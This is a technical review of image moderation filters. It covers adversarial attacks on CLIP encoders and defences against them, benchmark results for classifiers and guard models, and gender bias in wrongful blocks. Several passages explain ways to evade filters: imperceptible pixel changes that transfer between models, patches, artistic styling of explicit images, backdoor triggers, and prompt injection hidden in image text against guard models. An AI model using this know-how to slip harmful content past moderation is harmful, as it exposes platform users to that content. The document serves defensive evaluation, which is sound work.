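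An attacker could also make a filter block a harmless picture by moving its embedding towards a harm description. This takes more control than disrupting the embedding, but it seems possible with CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to make LLaVA, which uses that encoder, output one of six sentences they had chosen, such as advice to sell stocks. They succeeded in all 150 attempts while changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range. This is only indirect evidence about similarity filters, because LLaVA's language model receives more than the single embedding these filters use.

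### Attacks that carry over to other systems

Few operators train their own encoder. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, LAION's embedding classifier and NVIDIA's filter for training data all use CLIP ViT-L/14, which anyone can download. An attacker can search the encoder for weaknesses on their own computer, without sending suspicious pictures to a platform, and then try what they find on any filter that uses it.

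Schlarmann and colleagues measured how well this works for two systems that share the encoder but have different language models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They altered photographs to spoil one system's captions and then gave them to the other. The captions were scored with CIDEr, which is higher when a caption resembles those people wrote for the same picture:

| System writing the captions | Unaltered photographs | Altered for the other system | Altered for this system |
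|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 8.3 | 1.1 |

Photographs altered for one system reduced the other's score by roughly 80% to 90%. These drops are approximate because the researchers used more photographs for the first column than for the others. Two filters that share an encoder but use different harm descriptions might well be vulnerable to the same altered photographs.

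Some attacks also carry over between encoders. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single pattern and added it to every picture in eight recognition tests. They measured the accuracy of nine contrastive models that they had not used to compute it, including OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and a SigLIP model. On average, the models lost 75.6% of their accuracy when the researchers computed the pattern with a pool of 64 other encoders, and 48.4% when they used only one. LLaVA lost 25% to 40% of its score on four captioning and question-answering tests.

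Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found much weaker transfer between four of OpenAI's own CLIP models. The accuracy of ViT-B/32 fell by no more than 20% on several datasets when they altered pictures to mislead the other three models. In a separate study, *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same method and limit to mislead ViT-B/32 itself, and its average accuracy fell from 62% to 3%.

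The size of the changes probably explains much of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues allowed changes of only 1/255, while Huang and colleagues allowed 12/255, three times the size that a careful viewer might notice. Computing the pattern with many encoders also helped the attack. Switching to a less common encoder may therefore give an operator some protection from the smallest changes, but much less from larger ones. A platform that checks uploads automatically may have no one to notice the larger changes.

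Keeping the harm descriptions secret offers little protection against this kind of attack. Huang and colleagues didn't need to know the labels to compute a pattern that moves a picture's embedding away from its original position.

### Training on worst-case pictures

The main defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains an existing encoder further on pictures altered to mislead it. For each batch of pictures, a program searches for the small changes that do the most damage to the encoder as it currently stands. Training then adjusts the encoder to handle those altered pictures correctly, and the search starts again against the improved version. In symbols, the aim is:

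minimize over θ: average over x of [ maximum of L(x + δ; θ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the encoder's parameters, x for a training image, ε for the limit on each change, and L for the loss.

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues (2022) used a method called TeCoA to train CLIP to match altered pictures with the text labels for their correct categories. This raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

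TeCoA is trained with ImageNet's fixed categories. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this training does not account for changes in the similarities between pictures and other text. "Nude" and "violence" are not ImageNet categories, so TeCoA could badly distort the scores that a moderation filter uses.

Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. Its loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the altered picture and the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one:

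L = |f_new(x + δ) − f_original(x)|²

If this distance is small, the inequality above guarantees that the similarities to every possible description stay close to their old values. The training took about 0.2% of the computing OpenAI used for the original CLIP.

This table gives the accuracy in percent of CLIP ViT-L/14, averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The number after each method is the limit on changes during training:

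| Encoder | Unaltered pictures | Altered by up to 2/255 | Altered by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE lowers average accuracy on unaltered pictures by 6 or 12 percentage points, depending on the version, and TeCoA lowers it by 13 or 19. The loss varies widely between types of picture. With the stricter version of FARE, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, a test with common objects, but from 79.2% to 58.1% on kinds of flower and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. Accuracy fell most on some of the pictures least like ImageNet's. Explicit or violent pictures are also unlike most of ImageNet, so a moderation filter could lose more accuracy than average.

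Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures in other image models as well as CLIP. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones and finds a substantial loss, even between models with the same architecture.

### Newer training methods

Xing and colleagues trained the encoder in a way closer to OpenAI's original method. Instead of ImageNet's categories, their AdvFLYP method uses a million captioned web images from LAION-400M and CLIP's own contrastive loss. Extra terms in the loss penalize the encoder for moving too far from its original outputs. The researchers tested it on 14 datasets with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, so the figures are not comparable with those for ViT-L/14. These are average accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack, a demanding set of standard attacks, altering the pictures by up to 1/255:

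| Encoder | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 0.1 |
| AdvFLYP | 55.8 | 37.7 |

AdvFLYP beat TeCoA on both measures, while FARE kept more of the original accuracy but gave less protection. The researchers trained AdvFLYP only on changes of 1/255, and its protection fades quickly as the changes grow. Accuracy falls to 20% at 2/255 and 4% at 4/255.

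TGA-ZSR, an earlier variant of TeCoA, scored about 38% against two attack methods, roughly the same as AdvFLYP, but almost zero against a third, AutoAttack. A defence tested against only one or two methods may offer very little protection against an attacker who tries another.

Training with altered pictures from the beginning gives much better results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this with a model called ΔCLIP, using about a billion captioned web images. Averaging their published results for nine datasets other than ImageNet and its variants gives these accuracies in percent:

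| Encoder | Unaltered pictures | Altered by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher-resolution version | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 73.0 | 56.3 |

ΔCLIP appears to lose no accuracy on unaltered pictures, but it has a larger encoder than the other two and was trained on different data. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, might do better than 73%, and the difference would be the accuracy that ΔCLIP actually loses. ΔCLIP also did poorly on satellite images, scoring 37.8% on unaltered ones and 5.0% on altered ones. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's specialized chips. A small platform could not do this and would have to use an encoder that someone else has trained.

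Protection against pixel changes doesn't extend to written words. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an adversarially trained CLIP scored only 31.6% on the misleading text in RTA-100, worse than ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues noticed a related effect when they attacked a version of LLaVA built on ΔCLIP. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, parts of the sentence they wanted the model to output seemed to appear in the altered pictures, apparently because easier ways of fooling the model no longer worked.

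This protection does not reliably extend to patches either. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences against small changes might not stop large, local ones, and Huang and colleagues report that adversarially trained encoders are not robust to patches.

### Cleaning the picture first

Other defences leave the encoder unchanged and treat each picture before or during encoding. The method in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) makes several varied copies of an incoming picture and uses them to compute a correction that restores the embedding. With CLIP ViT-L/14, it reached an average accuracy of 61.4% on altered pictures without retraining.

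That figure probably overstates the protection. On a dataset of aircraft, the defended model correctly classified 31.3% of the altered pictures but only 28.0% of the unaltered ones. An attacker who knew about the defence could do at least as well by leaving the pictures alone, so the alterations tested were not the strongest possible attack on the whole system.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied strong random transformations to each picture before LLaVA processed it. This raised performance on altered pictures from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained models, with little loss on unaltered ones. They acknowledge that their simulated attacker had full access to the model but didn't know about the transformations. Random transformations would probably be less effective against patches, since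 the program Brown and colleagues used already allows for random shifts, rotations and changes of size.

A more direct defence against patches is to find the suspicious area and remove it. *PatchZero* (2022) describes a detector that marks the patch's pixels and paints over them with an average colour. It reports little loss of accuracy on pictures without patches, in tests on image classification, object detection and video.

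The closest measurements for CLIP concern planted triggers, which are patterns that an attacker teaches a model to respond to with a chosen answer by tampering with its training data. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) presents CLIPGUARD, a defence that finds and cleans image areas with an unusual influence on the embedding. In three kinds of test, it reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 82–97% to 4–6%. CLIPGUARD might also work against adversarial patches, since they too have a strong influence from a small area, but the published figures are for triggers.

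If the detector mistakes the harmful part of a picture for a patch and paints over it, it will hide what the moderation filter needs to examine. This risk doesn't arise in a test with cats and dogs. An operator could reduce it by scoring the picture both before and after painting over the suspected patch, and blocking the picture if either score passes a threshold.

### Whether to harden a moderation filter

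No published study appears to have tested a printed patch against a similarity-based moderation filter. The risk to such filters is inferred from research on object classification, where the evidence is much stronger for small pixel changes than for patches. Someone who uploads a picture can edit the file directly, so they don't need to print a patch. A filter on the output of a hosted image generator is less exposed, because the user can't edit the picture before the filter checks it.

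For most operators, the cost on ordinary pictures is likely to matter more than the gain on altered ones. With the milder version of FARE, accuracy falls by 6.1 points on unaltered pictures and rises by 43.1 points on pictures altered by up to 2/255. If every error counted equally, replacing the encoder would pay off only when attackers had altered more than about 12% of the pictures:

6.1 / (6.1 + 43.1) ≈ 0.12

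A platform worried about images of child abuse might accept many wrong matches to catch one more such image. To make that choice, the operator would need to know how often its own filter misses prohibited images and how often it flags permitted ones, but these studies measure only accuracy in picking the right category. They also don't report whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is greater for pictures of some groups of people.

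Running a hardened encoder alongside the original may be a better option. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA a FARE encoder, photographs altered to mislead ordinary CLIP no longer disrupted its captions. A large gap between the two encoders' scores for the same picture could therefore indicate tampering, and the operator could send such pictures for human review instead of blocking them. An attacker who knew about both encoders would try to mislead both at once, which is probably harder than misleading the original alone.

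## UnsafeBench and the guard models that read a policy

Researchers have tested most attacks on CLIP with pictures of ordinary objects. *UnsafeBench* comes closer to moderation by measuring how well eight image classifiers separate harmful pictures from harmless ones, and then attacking seven of them with altered pixels. Three of the eight are built on vision-language models such as LLaVA, which can answer written questions about a picture. Developers have since trained such models specifically for moderation. These guard models take an image and a written policy, and assess whether the image breaks the policy.

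### Ten thousand pictures and eight classifiers

The UnsafeBench team used 158 phrases for unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the results using the 11 categories of harm in OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E. After they removed pictures that nobody could judge, such as blurry ones, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were harmful. The three researchers agreed only moderately (a score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the classifiers' "errors" are disputes about the policy.

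The harmless images in UnsafeBench also came from searches for unsafe content, so they are harder to classify than ordinary uploads. False positive rates are therefore likely to be higher on UnsafeBench than on a platform.

Four of the five conventional classifiers use CLIP, but only one is a similarity filter in the strict sense:

- Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares images with its 17 harm descriptions.
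- LAION's embedding classifier looks for sexual content.
- MultiHeaded is an embedding classifier with separate outputs for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on 800 AI-generated pictures.
- Q16 compares images with two learned vectors.
- NudeNet, the one without CLIP, is a network trained on about 160,000 automatically labelled images.

The other three classifiers use LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The team asked each model three versions of the question about every picture and took the majority answer.

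### Scores by type of harm

The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful images that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This table compares GPT-4V with the best conventional classifier in each category:

| Category | Best conventional classifier | Its F1 | GPT-4V's F1 |
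|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Safety checker | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | Q16 | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Deception | Q16 | 0.652 | 0.673 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.648 | 0.738 |
| Political | MultiHeaded | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| Illegal activity | Q16 | 0.571 | 0.780 |
| Hate | Q16 | 0.533 | 0.423 |
| Public and personal health | Q16 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Harassment | Q16 | 0.475 | 0.681 |
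| Spam | None | – | 0.537 |

The researchers scored each classifier only on the categories it covered, which they determined from its documentation and training data. The safety checker therefore has a score only for sexual content. Among the conventional classifiers, only Q16 has an overall score for deception, illegal activity, health and self-harm, and none covered spam.

F1 scores are hard to compare between categories because they depend on the share of harmful pictures in each. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own filter, counts 683 harmful pictures among the 1,054 in the sexual category. A filter that flagged all 1,054 would block every harmless picture but still have an F1 of 0.79, about the same as the safety checker's, because F1 does not count harmless pictures that are correctly passed.

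The published error rates imply that about 16% of the pictures in the hate category were hateful, so flagging every picture would score about 0.27. Part of the gap between the scores for sexual and hateful images therefore comes from the different proportions of such images among the pictures tested.

The two classifiers also make different errors on hate, which their F1 scores don't show. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the others. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. A platform with human reviewers might prefer GPT-4V despite its lower F1. Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful pictures, including some with tattooed swastikas.

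GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost $20 per 1,000 images. Its overall score was 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when they defined what counted as unsafe. These figures are for a preview model from 2023, so they are a poor guide to current prices and accuracy.

### Paintings and grids

The safety checker screens AI-generated pictures, but it did worse on them than on web images. Its F1 score for sexual content fell from 0.833 to 0.727. The score for LAION's classifier fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. The score for MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated pictures, rose from 0.692 to 0.815.

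When the researchers grouped the misclassified pictures, two features stood out among the AI-generated ones, an artistic style and a grid of several small pictures. To test these features, they took sexual and violent web images that NudeNet, LAION's classifier or Q16 had correctly flagged. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and rebuilt it as grids of four, nine and 16 smaller pictures. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid larger.

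The grid result fits CLIP's weakness with explicit content that fills only part of a picture. The result for paintings depends partly on the policy, because the researchers counted a painted nude as unsafe but acknowledge that this is an open question. A platform that allows nudity in art would count some of these misses as correct decisions.

### Seven classifiers under attack

For the attack, the team sampled 500 pictures that each classifier had judged correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5/255. Robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still got right. The team left out GPT-4V because the attacks need access to a model's internals. These are the results for web images:

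| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| LAION's classifier | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 |

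FGSM changes the picture in a single step, PGD changes it in up to 100 small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the answer.

Averaged over the four columns and both sources of images, NudeNet's robust accuracy is 0.293. The CLIP-based classifiers average between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the source, and the researchers conclude that building on a large pretrained model makes a classifier more robust. But random noise rarely fooled the classifiers, so including it adds about 0.25 to every average. Without it, NudeNet averages 0.07 on web images and the CLIP-based classifiers average 0.22 to 0.34. An attacker would also choose the most effective attack, and under PGD all five conventional classifiers failed on practically every picture, so using CLIP offered no real protection against it.

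LLaVA looks much more robust, since 71% of its answers survived PGD, even though it uses CLIP's image encoder. That figure probably overstates its robustness, because Schlarmann and colleagues reliably controlled LLaVA's output with slightly smaller pixel changes. UnsafeBench's attacks on LLaVA may have stopped too early.

### From a phrase to a policy

A guard model can work from a paragraph that states what the operator forbids and allows. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) uses a default policy with nine categories of harm. Each category lists what images should not show and what they can show, so an operator can forbid pornography and still allow nudity in medical pictures. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a written reason.

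To teach the model to follow changes in the policy, the team took pictures that broke a rule, rewrote the policy to permit that category of content, and changed the correct answer for those pictures from "unsafe" to "safe".

Google's guard model, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), checks one policy at a time. The prompt contains the rule and asks whether the image violates it, and the program turns the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" into a score:

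score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Here LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word, and T and α are constants the operator can adjust. With T at 1 and α at 0, probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" give a score of 0.67. A larger α moves the score closer to 0.5. The operator still has to choose a threshold, as with a similarity filter.

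Guard models often still pass the image through a contrastive encoder first, and they can't recover details that the encoder has lost. ShieldGemma 2 is a further-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. NVIDIA built its Nemotron 3 Content Safety on the same model and lists the vision encoder as SigLIP, a contrastive model like CLIP.

*UnsafeBench* also offers a rough test of how much the language model adds. The researchers trained LLaVA on their labelled pictures and small networks on CLIP embeddings of the same pictures. On held-out pictures, the small networks did slightly better (0.859 versus 0.844). On five outside datasets, LLaVA averaged 0.815 and the small networks 0.703, but CLIP with learned vectors, the method behind Q16, reached 0.802. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because some of the averages in the paper don't match them. Much of a guard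 model's accuracy may therefore come from its training examples, while the written policy mainly adds flexibility.

### Three current guard models

Helff and colleagues tested LlavaGuard on 824 examples from their own dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version found 91% of the harmful images, and 88% of the images it flagged were harmful. GPT-4o found 56% of the harmful images, and Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations, found less than 1%.

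The paper measures policy-following by combining balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless images) with the share of permitted exceptions that a model gets right. A model that always answers "safe" has a balanced accuracy of 50% but gets every exception right, so its combined score is 66.7%. Llama Guard 3 Vision's score of 66.9% is therefore no evidence that it follows policies. The share of exceptions each model got right can be calculated from the published scores: about 89% for LlavaGuard's larger version, 82% for GPT-4o, and only 17% for ImageGuard, another guard model.

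In an audit of ImageNet, LlavaGuard placed about 36,000 pictures in the category for weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of them as violations. Its policy let it separate violations from other pictures in the category, which a filter matching the word "rifle" could not do.

ShieldGemma 2 did best on Google's own benchmark, with F1 scores of 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence. LlavaGuard, given Google's policies, scored 80.0%, 85.8% and 57.0%. But Google generated the benchmark images in much the same way as part of ShieldGemma 2's training data, which probably favoured its model. On UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled to fit its narrower policy, ShieldGemma 2's F1 score for sexual content was 64.2%, still ahead of LlavaGuard's 42.1%.

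Panchal and colleagues tested both models on the sexual category with its original labels. LlavaGuard was right 80.4% of the time. ShieldGemma 2 was right 64.8% of the time, which is the same accuracy as flagging every picture. The published scores imply that ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged about 80% of the harmless pictures. Panchal's company sells a competing filter, and its choice of prompt or threshold may have affected the result. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that the model is highly sensitive to the wording of the policy.

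Llama Guard 4, the latest version, is not a replacement for a similarity filter. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it classifies an image together with the text of a prompt, isn't designed to classify images alone, and doesn't support AI-generated images. That rules out using it on ordinary photo uploads or the output of an image generator. A copy of the model card hosted by NVIDIA appears to list a recall of 41% and a false positive rate of 9% for conversations with one image.

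Speed is also an obstacle. On one graphics card, Panchal and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per image for ShieldGemma 2 and 4.1 seconds for the larger LlavaGuard, compared with 7 to 35 milliseconds for four small image classifiers. On a more powerful card, Helff and colleagues report 75 milliseconds for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of LlavaGuard. It found 87% of the harmful images in their test, so a small guard model may be a reasonable compromise.

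### Which faults a guard model removes

Guard models do the most to fix narrow coverage, because an operator can add a rule against gore or self-harm in plain language without having to find one phrase that captures it. But a model that accepts a rule may not enforce it well. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 for only three kinds of harm and leaves others to future work. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that most guard models for images still work within fixed policies, and that these can get worse when the rules change. One successor, SafeGuard-VL, learns to describe unsafe content before it learns to judge it against a policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which introduces it, reports better results under changed policies than with earlier training methods.

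There is far less evidence on group bias. No published test appears to give error rates by gender, skin tone or age for LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 or Llama Guard 4. Google reports in its model card that ShieldGemma 2 met internal fairness guidelines, but gives no figures. The nearest evidence is Zawadzka and Głomb's comparison, in which some vision-language models were stricter with men and others with women. They also found that reasoning before answering did not consistently reduce the bias, though the written reasons made decisions easier to inspect. An operator who switches to a guard model might therefore still have a disparity between groups, but no longer know its size or which groups it affects.

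In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and Krishna (2025) used image-editing models to make pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature that makes one unsafe, such as an insulting gesture. Their 3,020 images exposed weaknesses in vision-language models. The same technique could produce the matched pairs needed for a test that isolates the effect of gender or skin tone.

Guard models can use the words in a picture as evidence, and larger language models are often better at telling a written word from the object it names. But harmful text remains a weak point. *ShieldGemma 2* excludes harm that arises from the combination of a picture and the words on it. Panchal and colleagues selected 44 pictures in which the text was the main concern, 25 of them harmful. LlavaGuard found 14 of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma 2 found 21, but also flagged 14 of the 19 harmless ones. The sample is small,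 but these false positives resemble the error a similarity filter could make by blocking a sexual health leaflet.

A language model also gives attackers a new method of attack, because it follows instructions. Meta acknowledges in its model card that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input. Text in an image could contain such instructions.

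The card gives a similar warning about adversarial attacks, and the results for LLaVA are too uncertain to count as evidence of protection against altered pixels. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes several newer guard models that use reasoning steps or extra training to improve their judgements, but those changes do not by themselves make the image encoder more resistant to such alterations.

### A cheap filter first

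Because guard models are slow, an operator can run a faster filter on every image and send only the doubtful ones to the guard model. Panchal and colleagues write that commercial services typically chain specialized models this way and that the details are proprietary.

In the earlier example of a million uploads, 1,000 of them harmful, the filter flags 900 harmful images and 9,990 harmless ones. If a guard model then catches 95% of the harmful images it checks and clears 90% of the harmless ones, the service blocks 855 harmful images and 999 harmless ones. At ShieldGemma 2's speed, checking the 10,890 flagged images would take about three and a half hours on one graphics card, compared with 13 days for all one million uploads.

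The guard model removes most of the wrongful blocks in this example, but it can't recover the 100 harmful images that the first filter passed. The share of harmful images that the whole system catches is:

r = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share that the first filter sends to the guard model, and r₂ is the share of those that the guard model catches. Even a perfect guard model can't raise r above r₁. If the first filter is Stable Diffusion's safety checker, most pictures of gore will never reach the guard model, whatever its policy on violence. If the first filter misses explicit pictures of one group more often, that disparity also remains. An attacker needs to evade only the first filter to get a picture through.

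Wrongful blocks are easier to correct, as long as the guard model reviews every flagged image. But some operators may prefer to block the highest-scoring images immediately and review only the middle range. A harmless picture that scores very high, perhaps because the filter associates the person in it with a harm description, would then never be reviewed. The two stages may also make the same mistakes if both use contrastive encoders, so the 90% in the example could be optimistic.

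In practice, the second stage may correct very little. KidsNanny's first stage, an image classifier and an object detector, takes 11.7 milliseconds. Its second stage extracts any written words and gives them, with the names of the detected objects, to a language model that never receives the picture. A model that receives only "person" and "bed" has little basis for overruling the first stage. On the 1,054 sexual images, the second stage reduced the harmless pictures flagged from 133 to 123 and the harmful pictures missed from 75 to 73.

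KidsNanny has one useful safeguard. It sends an image to the second stage if the first stage's result is uncertain or if the image contains text, so a harmless-looking picture with a threatening message still gets checked there. On the 44 pictures where text was the main concern, the full system caught all 25 harmful ones but also flagged 8 of the 19 harmless ones. The company's estimate that most images take little more than 11.7 milliseconds may be too low, because the system has to look for text before it can skip the second stage.

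To find harmful images that the first filter misses, operators have to check some of the images it passes. They could send a small random sample of these to the guard model or to human reviewers, and use the results to adjust the first filter's threshold. For rare kinds of harm the sample would have to be large, because only about one passed image in 10,000 is harmful in the example above.

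## Wrongly blocked people on platforms

A false positive rate of a few percent can mean tens of thousands of wrongly blocked pictures on a busy platform. Some filters make this mistake far more often with women than with men.

### One million uploads

Suppose a platform receives a million pictures of people, half showing women and half men. Suppose also that 1% of the pictures in each half break the rules and the filter catches 90% of those, so that only the false positive rates differ between women and men. Those rates come from the audit's web photographs, where the embedding classifier flagged 18.53% of harmless pictures of women and 0.66% of harmless pictures of men. The similarity filter flagged 5.545% and 4.112%, respectively.

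Each half contains 5,000 pictures that break the rules, of which the filter catches 4,500, and 495,000 harmless ones. For women and the embedding classifier, the calculation is:

harmless pictures flagged = 495,000 × 0.1853 ≈ 91,700

share of flagged pictures that break the rules = 4,500 / (4,500 + 91,700) ≈ 5%

The same steps give the other rows:

| Filter | Pictures of | Harmless pictures flagged | Violations caught | Share of flags that are right |
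|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | Women | 91,700 | 4,500 | 5% |
| Embedding classifier | Men | 3,300 | 4,500 | 58% |
| Similarity filter | Women | 27,400 | 4,500 | 14% |
| Similarity filter | Men | 20,400 | 4,500 | 18% |

The embedding classifier's flags are correct more than half the time on men's pictures but only about 5% of the time on women's. For its flags to be equally reliable for both, about 22% of women's uploads would have to break the rules instead of 1%. The similarity filter flags half as many harmless pictures overall as the classifier, but six times as many harmless pictures of men.

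The assumptions hardly affect the number of harmless pictures flagged, but they do affect the share of flags that are correct. If only 0.1% of uploads broke the rules, 0.5% of the embedding classifier's flags would be correct for women and 12% for men. The share also depends on the type of photograph. With the original assumptions and the classifier's rates on MSCOCO, the audit's other collection, it would be 15% for women and 53% for men.

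### When the picture alone can't settle the case

The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta pays to review its moderation decisions, examined the wrongful removal of two Instagram posts in *Gender identity and nudity* (2023). The posts came from an American couple who are transgender and non-binary. The pictures showed bare chests with the nipples covered, and the captions asked for donations towards one partner's chest surgery. Meta removed both posts under its rule against sexual solicitation, and human reviewers rejected the couple's appeals. Meta called the removals errors and restored the posts only after the Board took the cases.

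People made the final decisions, but automated systems flagged one of the posts for review three times, at least twice with a nudity classifier. Reviewers cleared it the first two times and removed it the third. The other post stayed up after reports from three users, but a reviewer removed it after a fourth. The Board warns that repeated reviews make a mistaken removal more likely. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, and one decision to remove it were enough, the risk after n reviews would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% after three and 34% after four.

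The Board doesn't describe how the nudity classifier works, so the case is not evidence about filters that compare embeddings. But any filter that uses only the image would misapply Meta's policy in some cases. According to the Board, Meta would forbid an image of uncovered nipples from a woman who isn't transgender, but allow the same image from someone who identifies as non-binary. CLIP would give both uploads the same embedding, so a filter using only that embedding would get one of them wrong.

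Similar complaints have continued. Cosmo.ph (2025) relays a Guardian report in which abortion providers and LGBTQ+ groups accused Meta of removing or restricting their posts. Meta denied that group affiliation or advocacy affects how it enforces its rules. The accusers don't identify a type of filter, and some of the posts may have been restricted because of their text.

### Scores for "racy" pictures

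The Guardian's 2023 investigation, available from the Pulitzer Center, tested image moderation tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. Microsoft's tool labeled a medical photograph of a breast examination as sexually explicit, with a confidence score of 82%. It gave a picture of two women in underwear a score of 96% for "raciness" and a picture of two men in underwear a score of 14%.

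One of the journalists then served as the test subject. He scored under 22% with a bare chest and long trousers, 97% in a bra, and 99% with the bra held beside him. The tool apparently reacted to the garment regardless of who was wearing it.

A similarity filter might make the same mistake if its model placed "bra" close to a sexual phrase, but the investigation doesn't establish how any of the tools work. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men, but the article includes no figures to support this.

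### Artistic nudes, and CLIP as a remedy

There is one published attempt to reduce over-blocking with text descriptions. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* uses 143 artworks that platforms, mostly Instagram and Facebook, had removed. The researchers ran three conventional image networks on them and then tried an OpenCLIP model with ten phrases. Five phrases described pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five described art, such as "Nude Portraiture". Each phrase counted toward its own category, weighted by its cosine similarity to the picture.

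These are the error rates in percent, with the missed pornography measured on 3,043 pictures from Reddit:

| Method | Artworks wrongly flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 4.2 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 5.3 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 27.8 |
| OpenCLIP with ten phrases | 15.3 | 17.2 |

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* presents OpenCLIP as a promising remedy. OpenCLIP missed less pornography than Private Detector and wrongly flagged fewer artworks, though only about nine fewer. Compared with NudeNet, it wrongly flagged fewer than half as many artworks but missed four times as much pornography. The pornography it missed mostly showed female models in refined poses and lighting, so people could probably evade such a filter by making explicit pictures look like fine art.

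Further training of the three networks on paintings and pornography helped much less. Afterwards, they correctly classified over 95% of new examples of both, but passed only about 60% of the removed artworks. Two thirds of the removed artworks were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so what the networks learned from older paintings may not have applied to them.

The researchers counted every artwork as harmless, but the platforms' rules were stricter. Instagram's guidelines, as the Oversight Board quoted them, banned most nudity even when it was artistic. Some of the original removals may therefore have followed the policy, and preventing those would require changing the rules rather than making the filter more accurate.

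Errors can also affect one person far more than others. Of 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, all three networks flagged 81, or 2.6%. They flagged 11 of the 53 by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, or 21%. A living artist whose work was flagged as often could lose about a fifth of a portfolio, even if the filter's average error rate looked acceptable.

### Lost reach and income

A platform can also hide a picture from most of its audience without deleting it. The Guardian posted its two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got eight views and the picture of the men got 655. The difference suggests that LinkedIn may have hidden the picture of the women, but two posts are too few to rule out other causes, and the journalists didn't establish that LinkedIn had used Microsoft's score.

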